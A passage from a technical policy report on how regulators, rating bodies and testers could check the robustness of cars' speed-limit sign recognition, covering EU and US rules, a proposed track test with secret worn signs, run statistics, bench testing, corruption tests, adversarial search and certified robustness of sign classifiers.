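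The regulation also allows third-party organisations with a legitimate interest in public safety or environmental protection to test for non-compliance, and requires manufacturers to supply certain data for this purpose. This could help a group such as Johanna.be or a university laboratory, but the data do not cover the classifier, and the organisation has to pay for its own tests.

Most of these checks compare a car with the requirements it had to meet for approval. A car that misreads faded signs can still meet all the detailed requirements, so a test that shows the misreading would not by itself establish non-compliance. The authority can also act against a compliant car if it poses a serious risk. Proving such a risk from sign recognition would be difficult while the driver can override the system, but easier if a false speed limit made the car brake hard on a motorway.

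Robustness tests could become a required part of surveillance in two ways. The Commission could add worn signs to the ISA requirements, and authorities would check this like any other requirement. Or authorities could agree on a common test for the existing duty to minimise errors and include it in their yearly programmes. The second route would be quicker, but a manufacturer could challenge the pass mark because it would not be set in law.

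### Why the AI Act mostly leaves cars out

Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It does not apply directly to sign recognition in cars, because the act largely leaves certain products, including vehicles that need type approval, to the older safety laws that already cover them.

Instead, the act requires the Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain future rules for vehicles. One such provision amends Regulation 2018/858. Another amends the article on automated vehicles in Regulation 2019/2144, but the ISA rules are based on a different article. Both provisions apply only to AI systems that are safety components, and a manufacturer could argue that a speed limit display only informs the driver. That argument would be weaker for a system that controls the speed.

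If the Commission carried Article 15 over to ISA, manufacturers would have to declare the system's accuracy and the metric they used, which could give buyers an event-based figure for the first time. The system would have to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, which could include faded or partly covered signs. It would also need protection, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail, a kind of attack that Regulation 155 omits.

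But Article 15 contains no test, pass mark or list of conditions. Copying its wording into vehicle law would create another general duty, like the one in the ISA regulation to avoid or minimise errors. The Commission would still need to specify the signs, the number of runs and the acceptable error rate. Engineering standards for makers could supply some of these details.

### Defects and recalls in the United States

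American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No authority approves driver assistance software before it goes on sale, and no federal safety standard sets a recognition rate for signs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall. It has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but not that the car violates a standard.

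Two recalls of earlier versions of FSD involved signs or speed limits. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because the software could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The software was designed to do this, so the car had presumably recognised the stop signs. In February 2023, a recall of about 363,000 cars covered several faults, including entering junctions with a stop sign without stopping completely and responding insufficiently to changes in posted speed limits. It is unclear from that wording whether the car misread a new limit, detected it too late or ignored it. Tesla corrected both with wireless software updates.

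In a June 2026 letter to ministers, ETSC mentions two more federal investigations into the American version of FSD, one of them into running red lights. As with signs, an investigator has to determine whether the car failed to detect the light or detected it and drove on. To find out, NHTSA can demand the manufacturer's internal records, which independent testers cannot do.

Anyone can petition NHTSA to open a defect investigation. A team that repeatedly showed a car misreading ordinary worn signs would have a reasonable case, particularly if the car also changed speed. A failure on one specially designed sign would be weaker evidence of an unreasonable risk, because few drivers will encounter one. To make robustness tests mandatory, NHTSA would have to adopt a safety standard with a test procedure. Manufacturers would then certify that their cars pass, and NHTSA could buy cars to check them.

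A recall can cover cars already sold, such as the older Teslas in McAfee's trial, which a stricter approval test for new models would not have affected.

### Great Britain and China

In July 2026, the British government decided to proceed with ISA. If Great Britain copies the EU tests, it will copy their exclusion of damaged signs and their distance-based pass mark. But it has its own approval scheme and can set different tests. Thatcham's engineer proposed a minimum of 90% counted by events, which would make the test stricter for undamaged signs. Adding a set of stored worn signs would test robustness. Manufacturers could object that a separate British test adds cost for a smaller market. Great Britain could largely answer this objection by using the same test drive as the EU and scoring it a second way.

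China's mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, GB 44495 and GB 44496, have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. They are largely similar to UN Regulations 155 and 156. In September 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, meaning systems that control steering and speed together. Its requirements included driver monitoring, and it was planned to apply to new vehicle types from 1 January 2027.

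A robustness requirement in a Chinese standard for combined driver assistance would cover sign recognition only where the system uses signs to choose its speed or route, so it would leave out cars that only display the limit. The test would also need to use Chinese signs and local types of wear, because passing with European signs is weak evidence of how a classifier performs on different designs. If China adopted a demanding test before Europe did, suppliers that sell to both markets might improve their classifiers everywhere, but a manufacturer could also use different software in each market.

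### Ratings can change faster

Euro NCAP's ratings have no legal force, but manufacturers value a good result because buyers see it. In its speed assistance protocol for trucks, Euro NCAP (2024) says it aims to raise the standard of the systems that type approval requires. Its 2026 protocols for cars have a similar aim, with points for up-to-date speed limit data and much longer road drives than before. A longer drive will include more worn signs, bad light and rain, but only by chance, and two cars may encounter different signs. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean greater robustness.

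Euro NCAP could test robustness by including a fixed set of worn signs in its track programme and giving points for each one a car recognises. It would not have to agree on a minimum score for every car. If half the cars on sale failed a legal test, legislators would face pressure to weaken it, but a rating would still be useful if half the cars scored badly, because its purpose is to show which cars do better.

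Euro NCAP can also change its requirements faster than regulators can. A UN regulation needs agreement among countries, and EU rules need a Commission proposal, consultation and time for manufacturers to adapt. The EU adopted the parent regulation for ISA in 2019, but the requirement applied to all new cars only from July 2024. Euro NCAP now revises its protocols every three years and can decide on the content with its members, which include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups.

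Ratings are limited because a manufacturer can accept a low score. Speed assistance is one part of the overall score, so good marks elsewhere can make up for poor sign recognition. Manufacturers also know the protocol in advance and may train a classifier on the signs used in the test. Euro NCAP could reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of wear it will use but keeping the individual signs secret.

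### Who pays, who chooses and what follows a failure

| | Approval before sale | Surveillance after sale | Consumer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Manufacturer | Public authority, or the third party that runs the test | Members of the rating body or the manufacturer |
| Who chooses the tests | Legislator, then the technical service, partly with the manufacturer | Authority or third party | Rating body |
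| What follows a failure | No approval until the manufacturer corrects the fault | Correction, recall or fine, if the authority can prove a violation or a serious risk | Fewer points, but sales can continue |
| Which cars it reaches | New types | Cars already on the road | Mostly popular new models |

Manufacturers pay for approval and can choose which EU country's authority to apply to, so an authority that added its own robustness test might lose applications to one that did not. RDW alone issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components. The risk of losing applications is a good reason to put the test in a common regulation rather than leave it to individual authorities, even though some could already ask for it.

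Surveillance authorities do not have this problem, since the manufacturer cannot choose who tests its cars after they go on sale. They can also choose the test signs after the software is finished, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for them. But their budgets are small, and they need a legal requirement to enforce. In the United States, NHTSA can act without such a requirement, but it usually does so only after problems appear on the road.

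A new test could start as part of a rating, where mistakes in its design could lower a car's score but not keep it off the market. Several years of results would show which kinds of sign wear current cars can handle and how much results vary between repeated runs. Legislators could then set a minimum that most manufacturers have already met. Until then, cars that recognize worn signs poorly would remain on sale, and their owners might learn of the weakness only if the rating body published the sign results separately.

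## Designing a robustness test for the whole car

A regulator or rating body can test robustness without seeing the classifier by driving the car past signs in a known condition and comparing the limit it displays with the number on each sign. In the test proposed below, the car drives past 59 speed limit signs that are worn, dirty, partly covered or badly lit, on a closed track. The testers draw the signs at random on the day of the test from a secret collection of about 300 that people can still read. The car passes if it displays the right limit for all 59. In a separate part of the test, it has to ignore signs meant for other roads and objects that only resemble signs. The proposal combines published methods with choices that a regulator could make differently.

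### The conditions

Most of the conditions in the table are ones that European type approval excludes.

| Condition | How to produce it | What to measure | Correct display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Old signs that road authorities have taken down | Contrast between number and background, by day and in headlights | Limit on the sign |
| Dirt | Dried mud or road film | Share of the number covered, and remaining contrast | Limit on the sign |
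| Partial covering | Branches or snow-like panels | Share of the number visible | Limit on the sign |
| Tilt | Adjustable post | Angle in each direction | Limit on the sign |
| Stickers and graffiti | Old signs from the road | Share of the number covered | Limit on the sign |
| Glare | Low sun, or a strong lamp near the sign | Light reaching the windscreen, and its angle | Limit on the sign |
| Rain | Sprinklers over the track | Millimetres per hour | Limit on the sign |
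| Flicker | Programmable LED sign | Pulses per second, and share of each cycle lit | Limit on the sign |
| Sign for another road | Genuine sign at an exit, or with a plate for lorries only | Distance and angle from the lane | Previous limit |
| Sign-like object | Advertisement, house number or sticker on a lorry | Size and distance | Previous limit |

A test of faded signs has to reduce contrast as well as colour. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), a study of sign recognition under graded degradation, severe colour loss lowered the accuracy of colour-based methods by at least 10%, but methods that used only brightness performed about the same at every level of colour loss. A sign that has lost its red ring but kept its black number could therefore be harder for some cars to recognise than for others.

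In the same study, accuracy did not always fall when the researchers added more dirt to the images, because the new dirt did not necessarily cover the sign. Testers should therefore measure the dirt on the sign itself. They should also clean the windscreen before each run, so that a failure reflects the condition of the sign and not dirt in front of the camera. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), a dirty lens could halve detection performance.

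Rain tests need to include night runs. The research system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) found only 21 of 39 speed limit signs in ten clips of recorded driving, about 35 minutes in total, and the paper attributes the misses to conditions such as night-time rain and heavy fog. But the system recognised at least one sign in nine of the ten clips, usually the first or second sign. A test that checked only whether the car eventually displayed the right limit would have missed most of these errors, so the test has to score each sign separately.

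A track 1.5 km long can hold six signs 250 m apart, which is far enough to keep one sign from interfering with the recognition of another in most camera views. Neighbouring signs should show different limits, because testers can't tell that the car missed a sign if the display already shows its number. The testers should also change the number at each position after every lap. Ma and colleagues moved the car away between runs to clear its memory, but changing the numbers lets testers spot a remembered limit without that detour. If the car fails on a sign, the testers replace it with a clean sign showing the same number and drive past again. A second failure would suggest a cause other than the sign's condition, such as its position.

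### Grading partial covering and flicker

Testers interpret words such as "light" and "heavy" differently, so severity needs a number. For partial covering, this can be the share of the sign that remains visible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that describe images in words, used 30 British traffic signs at seven levels of visibility from 100% to 10%. For speed limits, the visible share of the digits is more useful, because leaves that cover a third of the sign may hide only the ring and the white background, or they may hide the left side of an 8 and make an 80 look like a 30.

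An LED sign switches on and off many times a second. According to *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), people cannot see flicker above roughly 50 to 90 pulses a second, but it can produce stripes in a camera image, because many cameras record the lines of a picture one after another. If a sign pulses f times a second and is lit for a share D of each cycle, the chance that an exposure lasting e seconds catches any light is

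D + e × f, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the sign is lit for a quarter of each cycle and the camera exposes each line for one millisecond, which is plausible on a bright day. Only 35% of exposures catch any light at 100 pulses a second, but all of them do at 1,000, the refresh rate the EU catalogue requires. The following grades use the same assumptions.

| Grade | Share of the number visible | LED pulses per second | Exposures that catch light |
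|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80–95% | 500–1,000 | 75–100% |
| Moderate | 65–80% | 200–500 | 45–75% |
| Severe | 50–65% | 100–200 | 35–45% |

Experts cited in *Stakeholder engagement meeting to discuss the LED flicker rate safety issue*, from the American road safety equipment association ATSSA, suggest more than 200 pulses a second as a starting point. In this example, a sign pulsing exactly 200 times a second would still be dark in more than half of the exposures, although a camera with a four-millisecond exposure would always catch some light. A test report therefore has to record both the sign's pulse rate and the share of each cycle in which it is lit.

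The effect of the pulse rate also depends on the camera's frame rate. A camera that takes 30 frames a second captures a sign with 90 pulses a second at the same point in its cycle in every frame. The number may then be bright throughout the approach or dark throughout, depending on when the approach begins. At 97 pulses a second, the point in the cycle shifts from frame to frame. Since the testers do not know the frame rate, they should vary the pulse rate within each grade instead of using the same round number every time.

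Responsibility for a slow LED sign is debatable. The road authority could replace it, and Austroads' *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs* (2020) gives criteria for electronic signs to road agencies in Australia and New Zealand. But slow signs will remain on the road for years, and drivers can't tell that a sign they read easily is hard for their car to read. The proposal therefore includes slow signs, with separate results for signs that don't meet the 1,000-pulse standard.

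### Signs that people can still read

A car should not fail the test for missing a sign that nobody can read. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this principle into a requirement that a program can check. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. The method treats the model as a black box.

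The researchers first needed to measure how much a change degrades an image for a human viewer, since the same increase in brightness can improve a dark picture and ruin a bright one. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and defined the visual change as 1 − VIF. This value ranges from 0 for no visible loss to 1 when all the information is lost.

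About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight changes, including frost, blur and altered brightness. For each change, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of original and altured images and had five people judge every image, which gave 80,000 answers. They sorted the altered images by amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. For frost, this was a visual change of 0.84.

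A model meets the main requirement if its accuracy on images altered up to that point is at least as high as on the originals. A second requirement is only that the model give the same answer before and after the change, so testers can check it without knowing the right answer. None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

But the shortfalls were often small. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the images with added noise. Detecting a drop of this size in a car would take about 4,000 drives past clean signs and as many past degraded ones. The requirement can also be too lenient, because it compares the model only with itself. In an illustrative example from Hu and colleagues, a model that is right on one third of the originals and one third of the altered images passes. A test of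 cars therefore needs a fixed minimum accuracy.

The thresholds cannot be applied to signs either. For a collection of small, blurry pictures, the threshold for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Hu and colleagues stress that human results apply only to the task and kind of image in the experiment.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the same group, which collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 types of image change, this time with 16 categories to choose from. No model matched human accuracy over the full range of severity, and the gap was largest for blur. For one type of blur, an established benchmark with five fixed levels of severity covered only 56% of the visible range, while randomly chosen levels covered 97%. For one type of noise, switching to random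 levels also changed the ranking of some models. Testers should therefore draw severities from anywhere within a grade and use the grades only to report results.

Shen and colleagues also found that people were affected in much the same way by five kinds of blur, and likewise by four kinds of noise, so one human experiment could cover several similar changes. But models responded differently to kinds of noise that affected people alike. A regulator could use one set of human results for two similar kinds of dirt, for example, but would still have to test the car on both.

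Testers don't need to calculate the visual change for physical signs, and the measure doesn't work for tilt anyway. They can show each sign to 100 licensed drivers and admit it to the collection if at least 96 read it correctly, which establishes with 95% confidence that more than 90% of such drivers can read it. Requiring all 100 would be too strict, since people make mistakes even with clear pictures. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 participants recognised 93% of uncovered images of general objects and 85 to 87% of partly covered ones.

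A viewing time of 200 milliseconds allows a fair comparison with a network that processes an image once, but a driver usually sees a sign for several seconds. The drivers on the panel could instead watch a one-second film of the approach, which matches the clear view that EU rules guarantee the car. At five seconds per sign, including the answer, each person would need 25 minutes for 300 signs.

Films are unsuitable for testing glare, rain and flicker. A recording of an LED sign may contain stripes that people on the road would not see, and no ordinary screen is as bright as the sun. The panel therefore has to look at these signs on the track. Trafitec's *Legibility of LED based variable message traffic signs* (2023) describes a suitable method from Danish tests in 2008 and 2009, which first measured the distance from which each participant could read a message. The rule could be that 96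 of 100 people can read the sign from 28 m away, which is two seconds before a car at 50 km/h reaches it.

People can also decide which objects a car should ignore. An object would enter the collection if at least 96 of 100 drivers said it did not set a limit for them. The pictures by Ma and colleagues would not qualify, because 21% of participants took them for real signs.

One objection is that this criterion doesn't penalise a car for failing to read a sign that 85% of drivers can read, although the other 15% would benefit most from a correct display. Testers could also test cars on such signs and publish the results without counting them towards the pass mark.

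### A secret collection and a random draw

To keep manufacturers from training on the test signs, the regulator should publish only the conditions, the grades and some sample signs. An organization that manufacturers do not pay should store the actual test signs.

On the day of the test, a computer randomly selects the 59 signs, with a fixed number for each condition and grade. Without these quotas, one car might get mostly mild fading and another mostly severe dirt. The selection should also include sign designs from several countries. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) points out that a neural network may not recognize a German sign that someone who knows only Austrian signs would understand immediately.

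Each test exposes some of the signs, because the manufacturer's staff may be present and the car's cameras may store what they see. If a manufacturer has learned 60 of the 300 signs, and its car reads all of those and 80% of the rest, its expected score rises from 80% to 84%. The distortion is modest at first but grows with every test, so the body that stores the signs has to replace used ones regularly. A rating body could avoid most of the problem by asking manufacturers to submit their software before the season's draw and testing all cars on the same 59 signs. This would also make the scores directly comparable. Type approval goes on all year, so it would need different draws.

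A manufacturer whose car fails should be able to inspect the signs and the recordings, but should not get unlimited new attempts with the same software. A car that reads 95% of the signs in the collection has a 5% chance of passing a single test that allows no failures, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

Repeatability depends on the signs as well as the draw. Old signs keep fading, so the testers should store them in the dark and measure them before each season. They can reproduce glare with a lamp and rain with sprinklers. Copies of a worn sign would let several test centres work at once, but a printed copy may not reflect headlights as the original does, so the centres would also have to measure each copy's reflectivity.

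The test signs are not in any map, so manufacturers that rely on maps could argue that the test is unfair to them. But many temporary signs at road works are not in any map either, and they get dirty and damaged like any others. Testers should describe the results as a measure of how well the car reads signs, and cars can still get credit for their maps in the long drive on public roads.

### Deliberately altered signs

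There is a good argument for including signs altered to mislead a classifier. Such a sign meets the human criterion if people can read it, and it makes no difference to the driver whether the car failed because of the sun or because someone tampered with the sign.

The main difficulty is that the pass mark estimates the car's average performance over the collection. Shen and colleagues distinguish this from worst-case performance, which is what matters when an attacker chooses the alteration. An attacker looks for one sign that works, so a car's success in reading 59 randomly drawn altered signs is little evidence that it can read a sixtieth designed specifically for that car. Published alterations would also make a weak test, because manufacturers could train on them and 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on cars had no effect.

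The main set should contain signs with ordinary stickers and graffiti, including stickers that cover as much of the number as published alterations do. Deliberately altered signs should go in a separate part of the test, with results for each sign but initially no pass mark. The testers should keep the designs of these altered signs confidential and report failures to the manufacturer before publishing anything about them.

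### How many runs

To show a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, a test that allows no failures needs n runs, where n is the smallest whole number for which Rⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives 29 runs for a reliability of 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Reading three signs correctly, the minimum in the EU test, would show a reliability of only 36.8%, and only if the signs were drawn at random. In the EU test, the technical service chooses them.

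Testers must spread the runs over many signs. Passing one faded sign 59 times shows only that the car can read that sign under those conditions, whereas passing 59 different signs once each gives a result that applies to the whole collection. That result does not automatically apply to all worn signs in Europe, so the collection should consist mainly of signs from real roads.

Repeating every sign 59 times would also take a long time. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs past each of 14 signs, because someone had to drive back to the start after every run and change the signs by hand. At that pace, 59 runs past each sign would take about 40 hours, or at least 13 afternoons, since they worked only between 1 and 4 pm. They estimated at least ten hours for 30 runs per sign, a faster pace at which 59 runs would take about 20 hours. Driving once past each of 59 different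 signs would take about five hours, even at five minutes per run.

If the test allows no failures, even a car that reads 99% of the signs in the collection would fail almost half the time. The regulator can allow a few failures without weakening the conclusion if it also increases the number of runs. Passing the test in any row of the next table shows at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence.

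| Signs, one run each | Failures allowed | Chance that a 99% reliable car passes | Time at five minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 5 hours |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 8 hours |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 10 hours |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 15 hours |

For type approval, where a failure can delay the sale of a model, testing 181 signs would be worth the extra two days. A rating body could start with 59 signs and publish the number of errors instead of a pass or fail result.

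With 59 signs and eight conditions, each condition gets about seven signs. Seven correct readings out of seven show only that the car's reliability in that condition is at least 65%, so a car that reads signs poorly in the rain could still pass. To show at least 90% for every condition, the testers would need 29 signs for each, or 232 in all. A compromise is to test 59 signs first and then add 22 for any condition in which the car came close to failing, for example by displaying the limit late. The testers have to set the rule for adding signs before the test begins.

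False signs need more runs, but the testers can do them quickly. None of the objects should change the display, so the testers can place ten along the track and check them all in one lap. Thirty laps, with new objects on each, give 300 passes, enough to show that the car ignores at least 99% of such objects. If the testers used the same ten objects on every lap, the result would apply only to those ten.

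### Testing the camera on a bench

On a test bench, the camera films a screen, or a computer feeds images directly into the unit that processes them. The screen is easier for outsiders because direct input requires the manufacturer's help. The screen method also tests the lens, which direct input bypasses. Either method could simulate thousands of approaches to a sign in a few days, give every car exactly the same images, and simulate a rainy night at any time of day.

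The European Commission accepts a laboratory procedure in place of a track test only if it "has been shown to be equivalent", but the rules do not explain how to show this. Wang and colleagues doubt that even an indoor hall with controlled lighting would accurately represent outdoor conditions, and a screen is less realistic than such a hall.

Several technical differences could change the result:

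- The pixels of the screen have to be smaller than those of the camera's image, or a distant sign will look coarser than it would on the road.
- The screen must be bright enough, and its own flicker must not interfere with the camera.
- The car needs signals for speed, steering and position that match the film. Otherwise, a system that remembers a sign until the car passes it may never display the limit.

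For LED signs, the bench needs a separate light source. *Camera flicker response* (2022), from the equipment maker Image Engineering, describes one that can flicker at 10 to 500 pulses a second, with an adjustable share of each cycle lit. This range covers the moderate and severe grades, but not the mild one above 500. TransportationOps' *Machine Vision Interface with Light Emitting Diode (LED) Traffic Control Device Displays*, an outline for future research, lists motion blur, the camera's sampling speed, vehicle speed and data processing as factors that depend on one another. The bench therefore has to reproduce the car's movement as well as the flicker.

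To show that the bench is equivalent to the track, the testers should run the same signs on both and compare the results sign by sign, because the overall rates can match even when the failures differ. If a car misses ten signs out of 100 on the track and ten different ones on the bench, both recognition rates are 90%, but the bench test has reproduced none of the track failures.

The comparison also has to include signs that the car cannot read. If the car reads every sign on both the track and the bench, the testers cannot tell whether the bench can reveal a failure. They can increase the dirt or covering until the car fails on the track, even beyond what people can read, because the aim here is to test the bench. If 29 different signs that fail on the track all fail on the bench too, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the bench detects at least 90% of such failures. They need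 a similar check with signs the car can read, because a bench on which every sign fails would also pass the first check.

A bench that matches the track for faded signs may not match it for glare or with a different camera. A bench that is somewhat too strict, but not one that is too lenient, can still be useful for screening. Cars that pass would need only a short confirmation on the track, and those that fail could take the full track test.

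### Repeating the test after updates

EU rules require a car's speed limit recognition to remain reliable for 14 years. A car that receives four software updates a year would have 56 in that time. A full track test after each update would take too long, so testers need a smaller core set of tests, run mostly on the bench.

Half of this set should stay the same so that the testers can compare the old and new versions on identical signs, which is more sensitive than comparing two percentages. For example, an update that gains four signs and loses three gets a slightly better score, even though it fails on three signs that the old version recognized. The second requirement by Hu and colleagues suggests checking that the display changes between versions only where the old version was wrong.

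The other half should come from the secret collection each time, because manufacturers will soon know the fixed signs. If the new version misses a sign that the old one read, the testers should repeat that sign several times with both versions, because a sign at the limit of what the car can read may give different results by chance. Testing the old version again requires a second car, or at least a second camera unit, that still has the old software.

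Only updates that might affect sign recognition need a test. A change to the classifier, the tracker, the camera settings or the rule for choosing between camera and map might affect it, but a new radio menu should not. The manufacturer could declare which updates affect these parts, and the authority could check the declarations by running the core set on a few of the remaining updates.

A car's hardware changes as well as its software. Lenses age, windscreens get scratched, and a workshop may mount the camera at a slightly different angle after replacing the glass. Testing a new car with the latest software would not reveal the effects of these changes. Every few years, the authority should therefore borrow several older cars of the same model from their owners and drive them past the core set on the track.

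## Tests that need access to the classifier

A carmaker or supplier can run the sign classifier on a computer, without a car, a track or suitable weather. An authority that obtained the model could do the same. With this access, testers can try far more images than they could by driving a car past signs, search systematically for failures, and sometimes prove that a certain kind of failure cannot occur.

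| Method | Input | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption test | Many labelled images with rain, blur or dirt added in steps | Accuracy for each condition and severity | Failures on other kinds of images |
| Worst-case search | An image, the model and a permitted amount of change | A changed image that the model misreads, if the search finds one | Whether a failure exists when the search finds none |
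| Mathematical guarantee | An image, the model and a permitted amount of change | Proof that no permitted change alters the label | All changes outside the permitted set |

None of these methods tests the tracker, the map or the display.

### Large collections of degraded images

In a corruption test, a program adds a disturbance such as rain or blur to labelled images at several levels of severity. The tester runs the classifier on every version and calculates its accuracy for each disturbance and level. Because the same signs appear in every version, a drop in accuracy must come from the disturbance.

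Ordinary sign collections are poorly suited to such tests. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) says that most of them contain only mild conditions, lack labels for the type and severity of each condition, and give researchers little control over either. Many studies use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has images of 43 types of sign. According to *CURE-TSR*, GTSRB was recorded in daytime and includes 30 images of each physical sign. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used a version with 26,640 training images in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. At 30 images per sign, that version would show only 888 different signs.

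Even a change in brightness can cause many errors on GTSRB images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with dark and bright images of the ten most common sign types. Classifiers with standard training reached only about 50% accuracy when the brightness changed, and a training method that imitated the change raised accuracy by 10 to 20%. The work describes the dark images as taken at night, but if all the recordings date from daytime, the darkness probably came from shade or backlight. The result is therefore weak evidence about driving at night.

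Researchers built the CURE-TSD collection, from which *CURE-TSR* takes its signs, to address the lack of controlled conditions. It contains about 1.7 million real and simulated images. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* describes the real part, which consists of 2,989 Belgian videos with 300 frames each, or 896,700 images. The researchers kept the original videos as a baseline and added effects such as rain, snow, haze, shadow, blur and a dirty lens at graded levels. At 1,000 images a second, a classifier would process the 896,700 real images in 15 minutes.

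The published accuracy figures for these collections come from methods of 2017 to 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest, but a maker can run a current classifier on the same images. However, the real videos cover only 14 types of sign, and many are altered copies of the same recordings, so there are far fewer independent signs than the number of images suggests. Some signs in the videos are partly covered, but the labels don't record how much, so a tester can't use them to find out how much of a sign leaves may hide before the classifier fails.

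A classifier can also do well on one country's signs and much worse on another's. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a small network that recognised 96% of German test signs, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test included only sign types that also occur in the German collection. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a newer benchmark that covers these regional differences, rare signs and unclear images. The paper describes recognition under motion blur, bad weather, low resolution and glare as a persistent challenge.

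Any public collection of sign images may have been part of a production classifier's training data, which would inflate its score. An authority would do better to take its own photographs of signs, keep them secret, add the disturbances itself and have the classifier run on the results.

### Searching for the worst case

Some failures are extremely rare under random changes to an image but easy to find for someone who knows the model. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier reads a picture of 30 by 30 pixels as a 50 speed limit sign, and this label has a lead of 5 points over the next one. The picture has 2,700 colour values, and a barely visible change to any one of them raises or lowers the lead by 0.01 points.

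If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the lead typically shifts by only about 0.5 points. A tester could try billions of randomly changed pictures without seeing the label change. But if every change lowers the lead, the changes add up to 27 points, more than five times what it takes to change the label. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them for the same reason.

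A program with access to the model can calculate which changes lower the lead. An outsider has to estimate this from the model's outputs or use a surrogate model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of attacks that use the model. The paper covers AI systems in general, but this point applies directly to image classifiers.

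Saxena and colleagues ran a search of this kind on a ResNet-50 trained on GTSRB. For each image, a program designed a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture at a random position. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 76.6%. The study has no comparison with meaningless patches, so some of the loss may come from covering part of the sign. In a smaller network, a blank square more than three times as large caused an error rate of about 3% when it was at the edge of the image, but 50 to 59% when it was over the centre, where the number or symbol is.

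A failure found in this way exists only in a digital image. To learn whether it matters on the road, testers have to print the sign and drive past it, because distance, light and tracking may remove the effect. If the search finds no failure, a better search might still find one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had seemed to work.

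### The certified radius

A certified radius is a distance around an image within which no change can alter the classifier's label. The distance between two images is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1.

Randomised smoothing provides such a radius for any classifier. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most frequent label. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most frequent label has a probability of at least p₁ and every other label has a probability of at most p₂, then, as Cohen and colleagues proved, the certified radius is

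R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels at least 97.7% of the noisy copies "50" and at most 2.3% anything else. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.023) about −2, so R is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The smoothed classifier will still return "50" after any change of this size, such as altering one colour value by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

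The tester has to estimate the probabilities, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "50", the tester can say with 95% confidence that p₁ is at least 99.7%, which gives a radius of about 1.37. A larger radius at the same noise level requires more copies. Testing 1,000 copies of every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second would require 30,000 classifications a second.

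More noise can also increase the radius, but it makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of general photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct with a certified radius of 1 for 37% of images. The best noise level for a radius of 3 was twice as high, and at that level the share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy fell from 57% to 44%. These results are from 2019 and do not involve signs, but the conflict between accuracy and radius follows from the method.

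The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the maker smooths the classifier for the test but installs the original in the car, the certified radius does not apply to the car's classifier.

### How verification tools perform on sign classifiers

A verification tool analyses the network directly, without adding noise. The tester specifies an image and how much each colour value may change. The tool then calculates, layer by layer, the range of possible scores for each label. If the correct label's range lies entirely above the others, the tool has proved that no permitted change can alter the label. If the ranges overlap, it can divide the problem into smaller parts or look for a counterexample, which is an image within the permitted range that gets a different label. It may run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

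The 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues included three sign classifiers trained on GTSRB. It tested each classifier on three images, with five different limits on how much each colour value could change, from 1 to 15 brightness levels. This gave 45 cases, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

| Tool | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
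| Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

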